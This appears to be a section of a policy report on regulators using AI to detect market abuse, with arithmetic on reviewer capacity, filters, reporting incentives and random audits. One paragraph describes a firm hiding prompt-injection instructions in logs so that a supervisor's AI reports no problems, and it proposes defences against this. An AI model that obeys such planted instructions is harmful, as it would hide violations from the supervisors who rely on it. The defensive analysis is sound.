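Courts will usually want more than a model's score. The Cambridge report explains that a complex model can predict accurately without making clear which inputs produced the result. This is awkward for an authority that has to give reasons for refusing a licence. It matters less when investigators use the model only to decide where to look. In a spoofing case, the court would need the orders and cancellations, and it would hardly matter how the authority picked the account from 100,000 others. But in a collusion case, the main evidence might be a model's estimate that prices would have been 8% lower under competition. The firm could then demand the model's code, data and error rates, and an authority that rents the model from a vendor may be unable to provide them.

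The supervisor's model may also make the same mistakes as the firm's. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of firms and 48% of authorities used OpenAI's models, though the survey counts any use, including drafting emails. If the firm's controls and the supervisor's each miss 20% of violations independently, 4% escape both. If both systems rely on the same model and miss exactly the same violations, 20% escape, and the second check adds nothing. The true figure probably lies between these extremes, because two organisations can give one model different data and instructions. An authority can reduce shared errors by combining a language model with fixed rules or with a model from another supplier, and can measure them by running planted violations through both systems.

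A dishonest firm could attack the supervisor's model through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the model will read. Language models sometimes follow such instructions. A firm that knew a supervisor used AI to read its agents' logs could insert an instruction to report no problems. The supervisor would need to test its tool against such attacks and have staff read some of the original logs.

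### When human review becomes the limit

Suppose an authority has 20 reviewers, each with six hours a day for alerts, or 7,200 minutes in total. If an alert takes 20 minutes, the team can review 360 a day. In general, review becomes the limit when

N × m > R × T,

where N is the number of alerts a day, m the minutes each one takes, R the number of reviewers and T the minutes each reviewer has.

The team can keep up with 300 alerts a day. If firms automate more of their business and the number doubles to 600, a backlog grows by 240 alerts a day and reaches 4,800 after 20 working days. A new alert would then wait about 13 working days for a reviewer if the team dealt with the oldest first. The table shows how many reviewers the authority would need to avoid a backlog.

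| Alerts a day | 20 minutes each | 10 minutes each | 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17 | 9 | 2 |
| 600 | 34 | 17 | 4 |
| 3,000 | 167 | 84 | 17 |

An AI tool that gathers the account's history and related trades might cut a review from 20 minutes to 10 without making it worse. That would let the existing team handle 600 alerts. With 3,000 alerts, the team would have about two minutes for each, which is enough time to read the tool's summary but not to check it.

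The authority could instead let AI close the weakest alerts. Suppose 8% of the 3,000 alerts, or 240, concern real violations. An AI filter closes 2,700 alerts and passes 300 to staff, including 216 of the real ones. The share of real violations in the staff's queue rises from 8% to 72%, but the filter wrongly closes 24 real cases every day.

The team can find out how often this happens by reviewing a random sample of the closed alerts. At 20 minutes per alert, it has time for 60 more reviews a day, or 1,200 in 20 working days, and would expect to find about 11 real cases among them. If it found about 32 instead, the filter would be closing roughly 72 real cases a day, and the authority should loosen it. People can therefore supervise a filter without reading everything it closes, provided that reviewers can recognise a real case.

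Investigation is the next limit. Suppose most of the 216 real alerts concern firms that are already under investigation, leaving only ten new cases a day. If each case takes 40 hours to investigate, those ten need 400 hours, but the whole review team has only 120 hours a day. A better filter wouldn't help, because the authority would already have more good cases than it could investigate.

### Ways to need less detection

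Limits built into trading and payment systems can stop some violations before they happen. For agents that make payments, especially with customers' money, the Financial Stability Board suggests requiring human approval above a set value and restricting direct access to payment systems. Many brokers and exchanges already block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. The main objection is that such controls work only when a program can recognise the violation in advance. By adding up payments, a program can catch an agent that splits a large payment to avoid the approval threshold, but no limit on order size can distinguish a spoofer's bid from a market maker's.

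A duty to report lets authorities use what a firm knows about its own violations, and they can encourage reporting by offering lower fines. The discount needed depends on how likely the authority is to find the violation anyway. If the normal fine is €1 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, a firm that stays silent expects to pay €100,000, so it gains from reporting only if the discount is more than 90%. If the chance of discovery were 40%, a discount of just over 60% would be enough. The main objection is therefore that reporting works least well when authorities are unlikely to find violations themselves. A firm also can't report violations it doesn't know about, so the duty has to include a minimum level of monitoring.

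Authorities can also share monitoring with exchanges, online marketplaces, payment processors and other platforms that observe many firms at once. A marketplace with 5,000 sellers could notice that 40 of them use the same pricing software and raise their prices in the same second. The authority could then supervise one marketplace closely instead of 5,000 sellers. But the marketplace earns a commission on every sale, so it may ignore profitable violations. If it also sells its own goods, it could use the monitoring to study its competitors. The authority would have to test the platform with planted violations and give sellers a way to appeal.

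Random audits need the least data, since the authority examines a few firms thoroughly and raises fines to make up for the low chance of selection. If a violation gains a firm €20,000, the authority audits 2% of firms, and an audit finds 80% of violations, then the chance of a penalty is 1.6%, so the fine must exceed €1.25 million to deter the violation. Random audits also reveal what the alert system misses. If 400 audits find 20 violators and the system had flagged five of them, its recall is probably about 25%, although a sample of 20 leaves a wide margin of error.

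The main objection to random audits is that such fines may be both uncollectable and unfair. Many small firms could not pay €1.25 million, and a court may refuse to impose that much on one unlucky firm whose agent broke a rule without anyone's knowledge. The authority could require firms that use agents to carry insurance, but the premiums would burden small firms most.
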